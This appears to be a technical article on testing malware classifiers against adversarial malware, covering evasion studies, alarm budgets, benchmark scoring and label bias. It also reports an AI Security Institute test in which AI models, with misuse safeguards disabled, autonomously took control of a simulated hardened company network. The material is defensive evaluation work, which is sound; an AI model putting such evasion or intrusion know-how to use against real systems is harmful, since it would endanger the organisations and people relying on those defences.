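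Bostani and colleagues applied Rubik to Android malware, using two collections of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps in which roughly one app in ten was malicious. One feature set had 10,000 entries, most of them zero for any given app, and the other had 379. The classifiers were a linear model, a decision tree and a neural network. They trained more than 1,000 models over six months and estimate that covering every combination of settings would have required nearly 27,000.

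They then attacked the classifiers with altered versions of 1,000 malicious apps that the classifiers had originally detected. They used two problem-space attacks, one that assumes complete knowledge of the classifier (the informed attack in the table) and one that assumes none (the blind attack). The table shows how much adversarial training raised the neural network's robust accuracy, the share of altered malware that the classifier still detects.

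| Number of features | Attack used in training | Gain against the informed attack | Gain against the blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Informed | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Blind | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| 10,000 | A feature-space attack | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| 379 | Informed | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| 379 | Blind | 86.0% | 84.8% |

The limit on the number of changed features differed between some rows, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. In the first row, a team that trained and tested with the informed attack would have reported a large improvement, but the same training barely helped against the blind attack.

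Bostani and colleagues recommend testing malware defences against both an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier and one with none. A defence that withstands the first may still fail against the second. An attack's strength also depends on the ways it can alter a program, and the attacker with no knowledge may have alterations that the informed attacker lacks.

Their results also qualify the earlier finding that training on feature-space attacks does not help against working adversarial malware. In the table, such training helped the neural network against both attacks. It was of little use in some other combinations, and it could make a model worse on unaltered apps. On the larger feature set, training on one feature-space attack reduced the linear model's F1 score on those apps from 86.1% to 72.6%, while the neural network's hardly changed.

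Small changes in the settings could also matter. When Bostani and colleagues trained a decision tree to withstand changes to 50, 55 and 60 features, its robust accuracy against the informed attack was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, respectively. A team that tried only one of these settings could have misjudged the method.

To compare defences that start from different levels, they propose a measure of relative robustness. If U is the robust accuracy of the undefended classifier and H that of the hardened one, both in per cent, then

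relative robustness = 100 × (H − U) / (100 − U)

A rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% both score 50%, because each removes half of the remaining failures. The measure therefore counts only what the defence added.

Rubik has so far covered only static classifiers for Android, tested on stored apps, so its percentages do not apply to Windows products on a live network. The lesson about attackers probably still applies, because it concerns how the test is designed.

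### What a 98% evasion rate means

The target classifier and the way of counting matter as much as the choice of attack. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, from May 2026, describes two sets of altered Windows malware, one with 44,347 files labelled by malware family and the other with 33,596 labelled by type, such as spyware. The researchers ran five automated tools in six configurations and kept at most one altered version of each original file, mostly the one that a classifier trained on the 2018 EMBER data scored as most benign. The reported evasion rates against that classifier are 98.35% and 92.20%.

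These rates count only files that the classifier had detected before alteration. It had detected 73.4% of the original files in the type set but only 42.1% in the family set, or 18,750 of 44,607. Once altered, 18,441 of those 18,750 files evaded it. Across the whole family set, the share of files it missed rose from 57.9% to 92.5%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but anyone making a claim has to specify which one they used.

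Stronger classifiers were much harder to evade. The newer EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6% of the original family files, and the tools rarely evaded it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that the researchers examined through VirusTotal also held up well, although some weaker products did not. Files from tools aimed at the old classifier were especially unlikely to evade the leading products. A defence that stops most of these files may therefore be no better than an ordinary modern classifier.

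The researchers also did not check that the altered files still worked. They relied on the tools to make only changes that would not break the files, though they acknowledged that bugs can produce faulty programs. One tool sometimes returned the original file unchanged, or the same output for several different files, and they removed these cases. The published evasion rates are therefore for files that probably work, and the share of broken files is unknown.

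### Whether real attackers do this

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised adversarial defences. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most change a model's score, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. The paper supports its argument with three case studies from practice and calls for precise threat models that account for the attacker's costs.

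*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network-level detectors. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients, and its operators do not let them query it. Its features also depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines published examples of supposedly real attacks, most of them from a public catalogue run by MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker would want. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

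Recent incident figures fit this view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The figure covers how intruders got in, not whether they then altered their malware to evade a classifier.

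Simple tactics may also be common because they still work. If so, a better classifier would give attackers a reason to change tactics, and their past behaviour would be a poor guide to the attacks it will face. Attackers also don't need gradients to be dangerous. In Rubik the blind attack sometimes did better than the informed one, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* allows for an attacker who replaces gradients with random search. The evidence on real attackers is therefore a good reason to include blind attacks in a test, but it only weakly supports leaving out adversarial malware altogether.

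The main reply to the sceptics concerns the cost of attacks. Ben Dewar-Powell, chief information security officer at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), expects AI to automate every stage of an attack. He said in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that campaigns which used to take weeks could take hours, and that this would "completely change the economics". Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, is between the two sides. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports him saying in November 2026 that AI has not invented new ways to attack, but lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

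### The AI Security Institute's simulated company network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had endpoint protection and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no planted route for an attacker to find. The task was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

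AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models solved a hardened cyber range without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended simulation, in three of ten attempts. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

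Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards. The network had no real users or cloud services. Most importantly for a test of defences, no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them, although automated endpoint protection was running. The result therefore gives no evidence of whether defenders would have detected the intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise cautioned that it does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

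The models were also attacking a network, and nobody measured how well they could alter malware to evade a classifier. Still, the result makes it hard to justify a threat model in which attackers give up early because skilled labour is expensive. The models designed experiments, built tools and repaired them when they failed, and they worked for many hours at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Their safeguards were disabled, but that may not be reassuring for long, as Help Net Security quotes Haigh as expecting openly available models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

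Apruzzese and colleagues' request for cost-driven threat models and the argument from cheap automation thus both suggest that testers should start with simple, blind attacks, which are the most likely. Testers should also allow many tries, since automation is making each one less expensive. A separate white-box test is still worth running, because an attacker may have stolen the model or trained a close copy of it.

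### An adaptive attacker with a fixed budget

A fixed set of adversarial samples can show that a defence fails, but not that it will hold once attackers know about it. The samples in the May 2026 dataset, for instance, predate any defence that someone might now test on them. The neural network in the first row of the Rubik table looked strong until the attacker changed methods, as a real attacker would after a few failures. A test therefore needs an adaptive attacker, whether a person, a team or an automated system, that has a description of the defence and sees the result of each attempt. The people who built the defence should not play this role, because they have an interest in its success.

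An adaptive search has no natural end, so a vendor could stop after ten failed attempts and declare success, while a critic could continue until something worked and declare failure. To keep the test fair, the budget should be fixed in advance and recorded where neither side can change it, for example with a third party. It should cover the number of tries per file, computing time or money, and hours of skilled work, because an attacker who is short of one can often substitute another.

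The testers can choose the budget with a pilot on files that they will not use in the main test, increasing the number of tries until further tries add few successes. Success does level off for at least some attacks. In the Gmail study, widening the search beyond a certain point brought little improvement. If success is still rising steeply when the money runs out, the testers should say so, because more tries would probably have produced a worse result for the defence.

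In the main test, the attacker keeps searching on each file until the budget runs out or a working version evades the system, at which point the claim counts that file as lost. If the testers record which try succeeded, they can plot the success rate against the budget. They should also run the same search, with the same budget, against the undefended system. If the attacker does badly there too, the attack was too weak to test the defence, and the result is inconclusive.

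The plan should also cover runs that fail for unrelated reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs in AISI's test, and AISI reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Counting only completed runs is reasonable if the testers set that rule beforehand and disclose the lost run. Otherwise they could drop inconvenient runs as technical failures. If the attacker gets through after the budget has run out, the testers should publish that too, but as a separate finding that does not change the verdict on the original claim.

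A budget in dollars also needs a date and the names of the tools the attacker used. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same task as GPT-6 Astra for about 60% less money, so a sum that bought a weak attack when the testers wrote the claim may buy a much stronger one a year later.

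## Choosing what to measure and the pass marks

Under the sample claim for the adversarially trained classifier, the product could flag at most 0.1% of benign programs. Whether that limit is strict depends on how many benign programs the network runs. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 computers, the earlier layers of security software leave 100,000 program runs undecided each day, or 20 per computer, for a classifier to score. Ten of those runs are malicious. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company's analysts would get about 100 false alarms a day, or ten for every malicious run.

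### What accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier labels correctly, is useless on this network, because a program that called everything benign would score 99.99%. A strong laboratory result can mislead in the same way. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reports 98.35% accuracy for a new neural network on a test set of 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign files. It missed 245 malicious files and raised 253 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was more than 98%. A classifier with the same error rates would catch nearly all of the company's ten malicious runs but also raise about 1,940 false alarms a day. Its accuracy would still be 98%, but its precision would fall to 0.5%.

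At the 1% false alarm rate that researchers usually report, the company gets about 1,000 false alarms a day. Precision is about 0.9% at the 95% detection rate that Kaya and colleagues measured in a sandbox, and about 0.2% at the 17% they measured on endpoints. The total number of alarms is almost the same in both cases (about 1,009 and 1,002), so an analyst could not tell from the length of the queue that the classifier had stopped catching most of the malware.

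Axelsson did similar arithmetic for a small site that logged a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms and two intrusions a day, about 2% of the alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would still care about them. He also believed that a security officer who learned that most alarms were false would start ignoring them, even with time to check them all.

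Some benchmarks now include low base rates. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, has a test set in which 46% of the sites are malicious, but it also scores models on mixtures with base rates from 5% down to 0.05%. All four models it tested did worse as the base rate fell.

### Detection within an alarm budget

A more useful starting point is the number of alarms that people can investigate. In *From Hype to ROI* (2026), Casoria, Araldo and colleagues estimate that an analyst needs ten minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. They based these figures on their own experience and had senior practitioners review them. At ten minutes each, 1,000 false alarms a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The same calculation in SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives nearly 94 full-time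 analysts for an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day.

Ten minutes may be too low. In a survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, the median time for a thorough investigation was about 45 minutes. The median organisation received about 100 alerts a day from all its tools, so a single classifier with 1,000 false alarms a day would overwhelm it.

If the company can handle at most 10 false alarms a day from this classifier, it needs a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the usual laboratory setting. If the classifier still detected 49% of the malware at that setting, a third of its alarms would be real, but it would probably detect less because a stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate.

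In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Over 37 days, they scored about 92,000 new releases, 216 of which were malicious.

| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Detection rate | Precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.7% | 2.1% | 247 |
| 1% | 83.3% | 18.7% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 42.6% | 53.2% | 2.2 |
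| 0.05% | 35.6% | 68.8% | 0.9 |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review malware alarms, and they abandoned an earlier scanner because it raised too many false ones. Montaruli and colleagues calculated that, at about a minute per alarm, a detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate fits within that time. A paper that reported only the results at a 1% false positive rate would give a detection rate twice as high as the one PyPI could use.

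The threshold has to be fixed before the test, and the false alarm rate measured afterwards. When Montaruli and colleagues applied the 10% threshold to 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used, it flagged 46 of them, or 2.9%. The rate was lower than expected, probably because established packages look less suspicious than the average upload. It can also be higher. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a neural network that detected 99.9% of malicious Windows files at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. When Canale tested it on benign programs built with a set of development tools absent from its training data, it scored so many of them as almost certainly malicious that no threshold with a false alarm rate of 1% or less caught any malware.

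Canale also ranks all alarms by score and measures the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed a daily budget. In a simulated network modelled on a large technology company's, simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within a budget of 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. A system that combined weak signals about linked people, machines and programs found 71% within a budget of ten. The simulation favours such systems because it records everything. On a real log from a single source, Canale's detectors found the planted intruders within the budget only once.

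The budget is harder to meet on a larger network. When Canale made the simulated network ten times larger, the share of attacks found within the budget halved. If the example company grew to 50,000 computers, the same 0.01% false alarm rate would produce 100 false alarms a day, and the company would have to hire analysts or tighten the threshold.

Testers should also say what they count as one alarm. A harmless program that runs on 300 computers can set off 300 alarms, which an analyst may resolve together. Canale therefore counts attacks, alerts and dossiers separately. A dossier is all the alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours.

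The company should divide the daily total by the number of analysts on duty and check whether the analysts become less accurate during their shift, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines as one sign of alert fatigue. That survey treats the base-rate fallacy as a main cause of the fatigue. However, for ten years security teams have most often reported the number of incidents they handled, which "measures volume, not value", according to Crowley (2026) in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*.

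### Project Ire on a mostly harmless stream

A detector's precision can be high largely because many of the files it is tested on are malicious. Microsoft's AI agent Project Ire had a precision of 0.89 on nearly 4,000 hard files, but about 55% of those files were malicious, assuming its 4% false alarm rate is the share of benign files it flagged.

The other possible reading, that the agent wrongly flagged 4% of all the files, cannot be right. It would mean 160 false alarms and, at a precision of 0.89, about 1,300 correct ones. Since the agent caught 26% of the malware, the 4,000 files would have to include about 5,000 malicious ones.

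Suppose that one file in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 files, the agent would flag 26 of the 100 malicious ones and about 4,000 of the benign ones, so its precision would be about 0.6%. On the example company's 100,000 runs, it would find two or three malicious runs a day among about 4,000 false alarms.

The formula for precision can be turned around to set a pass mark. With B for the base rate, D for the detection rate and P for the precision the company wants, the highest acceptable false alarm rate is

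F = D × B / (1 − B) × (1 − P) / P

Project Ire would need a false alarm rate of about 0.003%, about 1,200 times lower than Microsoft measured, to keep its precision of 0.89 on a stream with one malicious file in 1,000. The example company needs a rate of about 0.005%, or five false alarms a day, if it wants half of its alarms to be real and expects to detect 49% of the malware.

### What a defence costs in false alarms

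Suppose that one of the company's ten malicious runs a day is adversarial. A new defence raises the detection rate for such runs from 20% to 70%, but doubles the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.02%. On average, the company detects one more adversarial run every two days and gets 10 more false alarms a day.

That is 20 extra false alarms for each extra detection. At ten minutes each, they take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which costs about $210 at the hourly rates Casoria and colleagues use. At 45 minutes each, they take 15 hours. Either amount of time may be justified if the extra detection is ransomware.

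The gain would disappear if the defence lowered the detection rate on the other nine malicious runs, which are ordinary malware, by about six percentage points. The company could also have kept the old classifier and loosened its threshold, accepting the same 10 extra false alarms. If that raised detection by five percentage points across all ten runs, it would gain the same half a detection without the defence. Testers should therefore compare the old and new classifiers at the same false alarm rate, and report results for ordinary and adversarial malware separately.

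Montaruli and colleagues compared a detector of malicious Python packages with and without adversarial training, first in the laboratory and then on new PyPI releases. They generated adversarial samples by automatically rewriting malicious packages without breaking them. In the laboratory, adversarial training raised the detection rate for altered packages from 24% to 87%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. They then ran both versions on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days. Each version raised 1,210 false alarms. The undefended version found 242 of the 354 malicious packages, and the defended one found 246. The defended version caught six more of the disguised packages and two fewer of the others.

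Even those four extra packages may overstate the defence's benefit, because Montaruli and colleagues tried ten proportions of adversarial samples in training and chose the one that gave the best results on these same releases. The other nine versions all found fewer malicious packages than the undefended classifier did.

The 37 days of later releases are a fairer test, because the proportion was already fixed. The defended version found 153 of the 216 malicious packages and the undefended one found 147, again with almost the same number of false alarms. With the earlier releases added to the training data, the defended version found 180 and the undefended one 167. The defence therefore helped on live data by three to six percentage points, compared with 63 points in the laboratory.

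One reason for the difference is that few attackers were using these disguises. Only 66 of the 254 malicious packages that either version found in the first 80 days were disguised in any of the ways the researchers had studied. The live result measures the benefit against current attackers, and the laboratory result is closer to the benefit if attackers change tactics. A company needs both figures, because a defence that adds little today may matter a lot if disguises become common.

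### Detection against attacker effort

The 70% in the example is also incomplete without a measure of the effort behind the attack. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) measures detection over a range of attack strengths. It uses 5,000 malicious Windows programs altered by several automated methods, some of which changed a few dozen bytes while others added megabytes. An attack could query the classifier up to 500 times per file.

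They measure the size of a change, ε, by the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original file into the altered one. The detection rate DR(ε) is the share of altered files that a classifier still detects when the attacker has a budget of ε bytes. Plotted against ε, it gives a robustness curve. The robustness score is the area under the curve, divided by the largest change in the benchmark so that it lies between 0 and 1:

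R = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ DR(ε) dε, taken from 0 to ε_max

A classifier that detects everything at every budget scores 1. Testing every budget would be impractical, so the researchers approximate the area from the attacks they ran.

The curve can show failures that a test at one attack strength would miss. A classifier that treats each program as an image had an F-measure of 0.97 on unaltered files but a robustness score of 0.01, because even the weakest attacks defeated it. But the area under the curve can hide useful detail. The two most robust classifiers scored 0.80 and 0.79, but their curves cross, and the second does better only once the attacker has added several megabytes.

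The formula also gives most of the weight to very large changes. If the largest change were five million bytes, all changes up to 4,096 bytes would account for less than 0.1% of the area. A classifier could in principle miss every lightly altered file and still score close to 1.

The number of bytes changed is a poor measure of effort, since adding a megabyte of harmless content may be easier for an attacker than finding the right few bytes to change. For a decision about a live network, it makes more sense to plot detection against the attacker's tries, hours or money. Suppose one defence detects 95% of altered files after one try each and 45% after 200, while another detects 72% and 68%. The first is better against careless attackers, and the second is better against anyone who automates the search.

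A good robustness score can also result from a weakness in the attack. The classifier that scored 0.79 is a neural network that examines only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so content added after that point has no effect on it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have helped its score. An attacker who knew about the limit could concentrate on the first 100 kilobytes.

### EXE-Bench's four scores

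EXE-Bench ranks 30 static classifiers by the average of four scores, including robustness. All 30 classifiers were trained on the same set of about 600,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier, which removes a common obstacle to comparing published results.

The performance score is the F-measure on held-out files from the same collection. For the six ordinary classifiers, the researchers set the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1%. The other 24 use certified smoothing and decide by majority vote, so their false alarm rates are not fixed. The stability score is the average F-measure over ten periods between 2019 and 2022, weighted by the number of files in each. The speed score is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds the classifier takes per file on an ordinary processor, so instant classification would score 1.

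The table compares three of the models. EMBER GBDT is a set of decision trees that uses the EMBER features. MalConv is a neural network that works directly on the file's bytes. BBDnnRsDel is the 100-kilobyte network combined with the certified smoothing method RS-Del.

| Model | Performance | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
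| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| BBDnnRsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

An ordinary offline test would rate the first two equally. On later files, MalConv's F-measure drops to about half, and altered files usually get past it. EMBER GBDT came first overall, which suggests that expert-chosen features still have advantages over raw bytes, at least with this amount of training data.

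However, the performance score has the problem described above, because the test set is close to balanced and 1% is a high false alarm rate. If EMBER GBDT detected 99% of the malicious runs in the example company with that false alarm rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for ten correct ones, and its F-measure would be about 0.02 instead of 0.99.

Equal weights are hard to justify because the four scales aren't comparable. A gap of 0.9 in speed means the difference between a few hundredths of a second and three seconds. It counts as much as a gap of 0.9 in robustness, which separates a classifier that resists nearly every attack from one that resists almost none. When Ponte and colleagues left out the speed score, BBDnnRsDel moved from 22nd place to 4th.

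They defend the average by pointing out that the four rankings agree moderately, and they published a dashboard where users can change the weights. That helps, but any weighted average still lets a strength offset a weakness. MalConv's speed partly makes up for its poor robustness in the ranking, though speed wouldn't protect anyone from an altered file. Setting a minimum mark for each measure avoids this.

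EXE-Bench does not yet compare adversarial training with other defences because the computation would take too long. The fastest published method took 5.7 days on fewer than half as many files. Attacking the certified models directly would also have taken too much computation, so EXE-Bench tested them only with files altered to beat other classifiers. Their robustness scores, including BBDnnRsDel's 0.61, are therefore probably too high.

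### Delay and computing load

BBDnnRsDel's speed score of 0.05 corresponds to about three seconds per file, EMBER GBDT's 0.87 to 0.14 seconds and MalConv's 0.98 to 0.02 seconds. At 20 program runs a day, even the slowest would use only about a minute of processing time on each of the company's computers. But if the software blocks each program until it reaches a verdict, users would wait about three seconds at every start, which many would find unacceptable. Testers should therefore report both the processing time and the delay for users.

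A pass mark for delay should cover the slowest 1% of files as well as the average, because an average can hide long waits. In Canale's measurements, the endpoint software took 0.25 milliseconds to prepare a typical new file for scoring, but more than 5 milliseconds for 7% to 8% of files, mostly the largest ones.

The delay also depends on the base rate of malware. The single-threshold version of OBELISK, the pipeline that Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built, emulates every benign program that is not on the allowlist. It averaged at least four seconds per file on a test set that was about half benign. On a network where nearly every file is benign, the average would be closer to eight seconds, the time one emulation takes.

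Attacks can raise the load even when they fail. Ponte and colleagues found that altered files took longer to process because they were larger and because more of them got past the early layers and went to the emulator. They plan to study whether an attacker could deliberately overload a system this way. Testers should therefore measure delay and load while the adversarial samples are running, as well as during normal operation.

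### Time to detection and harm before the block

A detection rate counts a program stopped at once and one stopped an hour later as equal successes. Security teams usually split the time after an alarm into stages. Casoria and colleagues define the time to pick up as the time from the alarm until an analyst starts on it, and the time to analyse as the time from then until the analysis is complete. In Prophet Security's survey, these averaged 55 and 75 minutes, or 130 minutes together. Casoria and colleagues also cite a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to spread from the first computer to others. A response that waits for an analyst will therefore often come too late to contain an attack.

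This is a reason to let the classifier block programs by itself, but then each false alarm stops someone's work. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, the example company's software would wrongly block 20 program runs a day.

Testers should measure detection time from the program's first harmful action, since that is when the damage starts. They should not average over detected programs only, because a classifier that catches a few obvious programs in a second and misses the rest would have an excellent average. A better measure is the share of all malicious runs that the software stops within a set time, such as ten seconds, because it also counts the misses.

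How much harm a program does before it is blocked depends on what it is. If ransomware encrypts 100 files a second, blocking it after five seconds leaves 500 files encrypted, and blocking it after a minute leaves 6,000. A program that steals passwords may need only a fraction of a second. For each type of malware, the testers can list the harmful actions that matter and record how many files each program encrypted, how many passwords it read, how much data it sent out of the network and how many other computers it reached.

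Laboratory tests that score complete traces cannot supply this figure, because the damage is done by the end of the trace. The figure is especially important for layered products. Ponte and colleagues warn that when the final analysis takes place in the cloud, an attacker who evades the local layers may have time to compromise the computer before the verdict comes back.

### Telemetry lost under load

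Telemetry is the data that security software collects about what programs do. A busy computer or an overloaded server may drop some of this data or deliver it late. The classifier then has an incomplete trace to score, or none, whereas an offline test contains only recorded traces.

If a share L of malicious runs leaves no usable trace, the real detection rate is (1 − L) × D, where D is the detection rate among the runs that were recorded. With a D of 49% and a loss of 10%, the real rate is 44%. Losses are unlikely to be spread evenly between malicious and benign runs, because malware that encrypts thousands of files also produces a burst of records. If the recording software lost half the malicious runs, the real rate would be about 25%, even if it recorded nearly every benign run.

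To measure lost and delayed records, testers can run a harmless program that performs a numbered series of actions on some of the computers, both at quiet times and under heavy load. Gaps in the numbers give the share of lost records, and the arrival times give the delay. Testers can use Canale's simulator to find out how these losses and delays affect detection. It can drop or delay records while leaving the rest of the simulated network unchanged, so any change in the result comes from the missing or late records.

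### A sample sheet of pass marks

The company should write down its pass marks, and the reason for each, before the test. Suppose it has two analysts who can each spend two and a half hours a day on this classifier's alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, each can handle 15 a day. The company sets the threshold on benign runs from the previous month and then keeps it fixed. The marks below are illustrative and apply to the defended classifier, which must meet all of them.

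| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | At most 0.02% of benign runs, or 20 a day | Leaves room for correct alarms within the analysts' time |
| Alarms per analyst | At most 15 a day on average and 30 on the worst day | Two and a half hours at ten minutes each, with double that on rare days |
| Detection of ordinary malware | At least 45%, and at most two points below the old classifier at the same false alarm rate | A loss of about six points would cancel the gain on adversarial malware |
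| Detection of adversarial malware | At least 90% of files after one try each, 80% after 20 and 70% after 200 | An attacker can automate the tries |
| Gain over the old classifier | At least 30 points more adversarial malware detected after 200 tries, at the same false alarm rate | Otherwise a looser threshold might do as well |
| Time to detection | At least 40% of all malicious runs stopped within ten seconds of the first harmful action | Counts missed programs as well as slow verdicts |
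| Harm before the block | At most 100 files encrypted in nine out of ten blocked ransomware runs | The company can restore that many from backups within an hour |
| Delay | Half of program starts delayed by less than 0.05 seconds, and 99% by less than one second | Users tolerate a rare wait but not a constant one |
| Computing load | At most 2% of processor time, including while the adversarial samples run | Older laptops have little to spare |
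| Lost telemetry | At most 0.5% of numbered test records lost on an ordinary day and 2% in the busiest hour | Lost records lower the real detection rate |

The defence from the earlier example could meet the first two marks. With 20 false alarms and about five correct ones a day, each analyst would have 12 or 13 alarms to check. If the trial produced 30 false alarms a day, the defence would fail, even if it met every other mark. The company could then choose a stricter threshold, but it would have to test it on new data, because a threshold chosen to fit the trial's results would automatically pass on them.

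## Labels and sample size on a live network

The sample pass marks require the classifier to detect at least 45% of ordinary malware. To check this, the company has to know the total number of malicious runs, including those the classifier missed. In an offline test, the labels supply this number. On a live network, analysts investigate what the classifier flags and rarely look at anything else, so they can work out its precision but not its detection rate. If they counted only confirmed malware, they would conclude that the classifier caught everything.

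Lenders have the same problem, because a bank finds out whether an applicant would default only if it grants the loan. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show that performance figures based on such labels are biased, because the model's decisions determine which labels exist. Testers can look for the missing labels in several places, each with its own bias.

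| Source of labels | Main problem | Effect on the measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for later verdicts | Malware that nobody ever recognises counts as benign | Too high |
| Votes among antivirus engines | Engines influence one another and miss the same files | Usually too high |
| Expert review of alarms | Covers only what the classifier flagged | Cannot be calculated |
| Random audit of unflagged runs | Finds almost no malware, so reviewers' mistakes dominate | Unbiased with perfect reviewers, otherwise far too low |
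| Seeded samples, which testers plant with a known label | Testers choose the attacks | Depends on how closely the samples resemble real attacks |

### Waiting for later verdicts

Waiting for labels takes little effort, and antivirus companies often recognise a file as malware some time after they first see it. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) studied 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal. Of the files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost five or more. *SEED* (2026), which presents a method for keeping malware classifiers up to date, tests label delays of one, three and 11 months because earlier studies found that labels can take weeks to several months to settle.

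Some verdicts take longer. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 Android malware samples that security experts had described in public reports. For 28% of them, the report came out more than a year after the sample first reached VirusTotal.

Late labels are suitable for scoring a classifier but not for training it. Miller and colleagues retrained a classifier every week and tested it on the following week's files. With the training labels available at the time, it detected 72% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. With labels from months later, it detected 91%, which no company could have achieved because those labels did not exist yet.

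Even late verdicts make a classifier look better than it is. A file that attackers built for one company may never reach another vendor, and an adversarial sample that fools every vendor keeps its benign label. Prati and de Faria propose weighting each unlabelled item by the model's estimated probability that it is malicious, after correcting that probability against the labels that have arrived. A run with a probability of 2% would count as 0.02 of a malicious run. This recovered the detection rate on some of their real datasets, but the method is unsuitable for adversarial malware. Attackers design those samples to get low scores, so the estimate would hide the misses that matter most.

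Waiting also yields too few cases. In the example company, one malicious run a day is adversarial, so at best 30 cases come to light in a month. The usual 95% margin of error for a detection rate D measured on n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(D × (1 − D) / n)

If a defence detects half of 30 malware cases, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 18 percentage points either way, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Reducing the margin to five points would require about 384 cases. Collecting them would take more than a year, and by then both the malware and the product would have changed.

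### Votes among antivirus engines

Most researchers label files by counting how many engines on VirusTotal flag them. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 counted engines this way, and 50 of those called a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it.

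Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. More than half of the changes in verdict were reversals that lasted about a day. Requiring several votes filtered out most of this noise, but requiring only one did not. However, raising the requirement from four votes to ten removed 58% of the malware in *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps. The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds fluctuated within four months.

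The votes are also not independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts, and others whose verdicts probably followed another engine's. Ten votes may therefore represent only a few separate judgements. Bai and colleagues compared two tools that work out a malware family's name from the engines' output. The tools agreed with each other but contradicted the expert reports on 25% of the samples that both had named. Family names are harder to settle than whether a file is malicious, but shared mistakes among engines can affect both.

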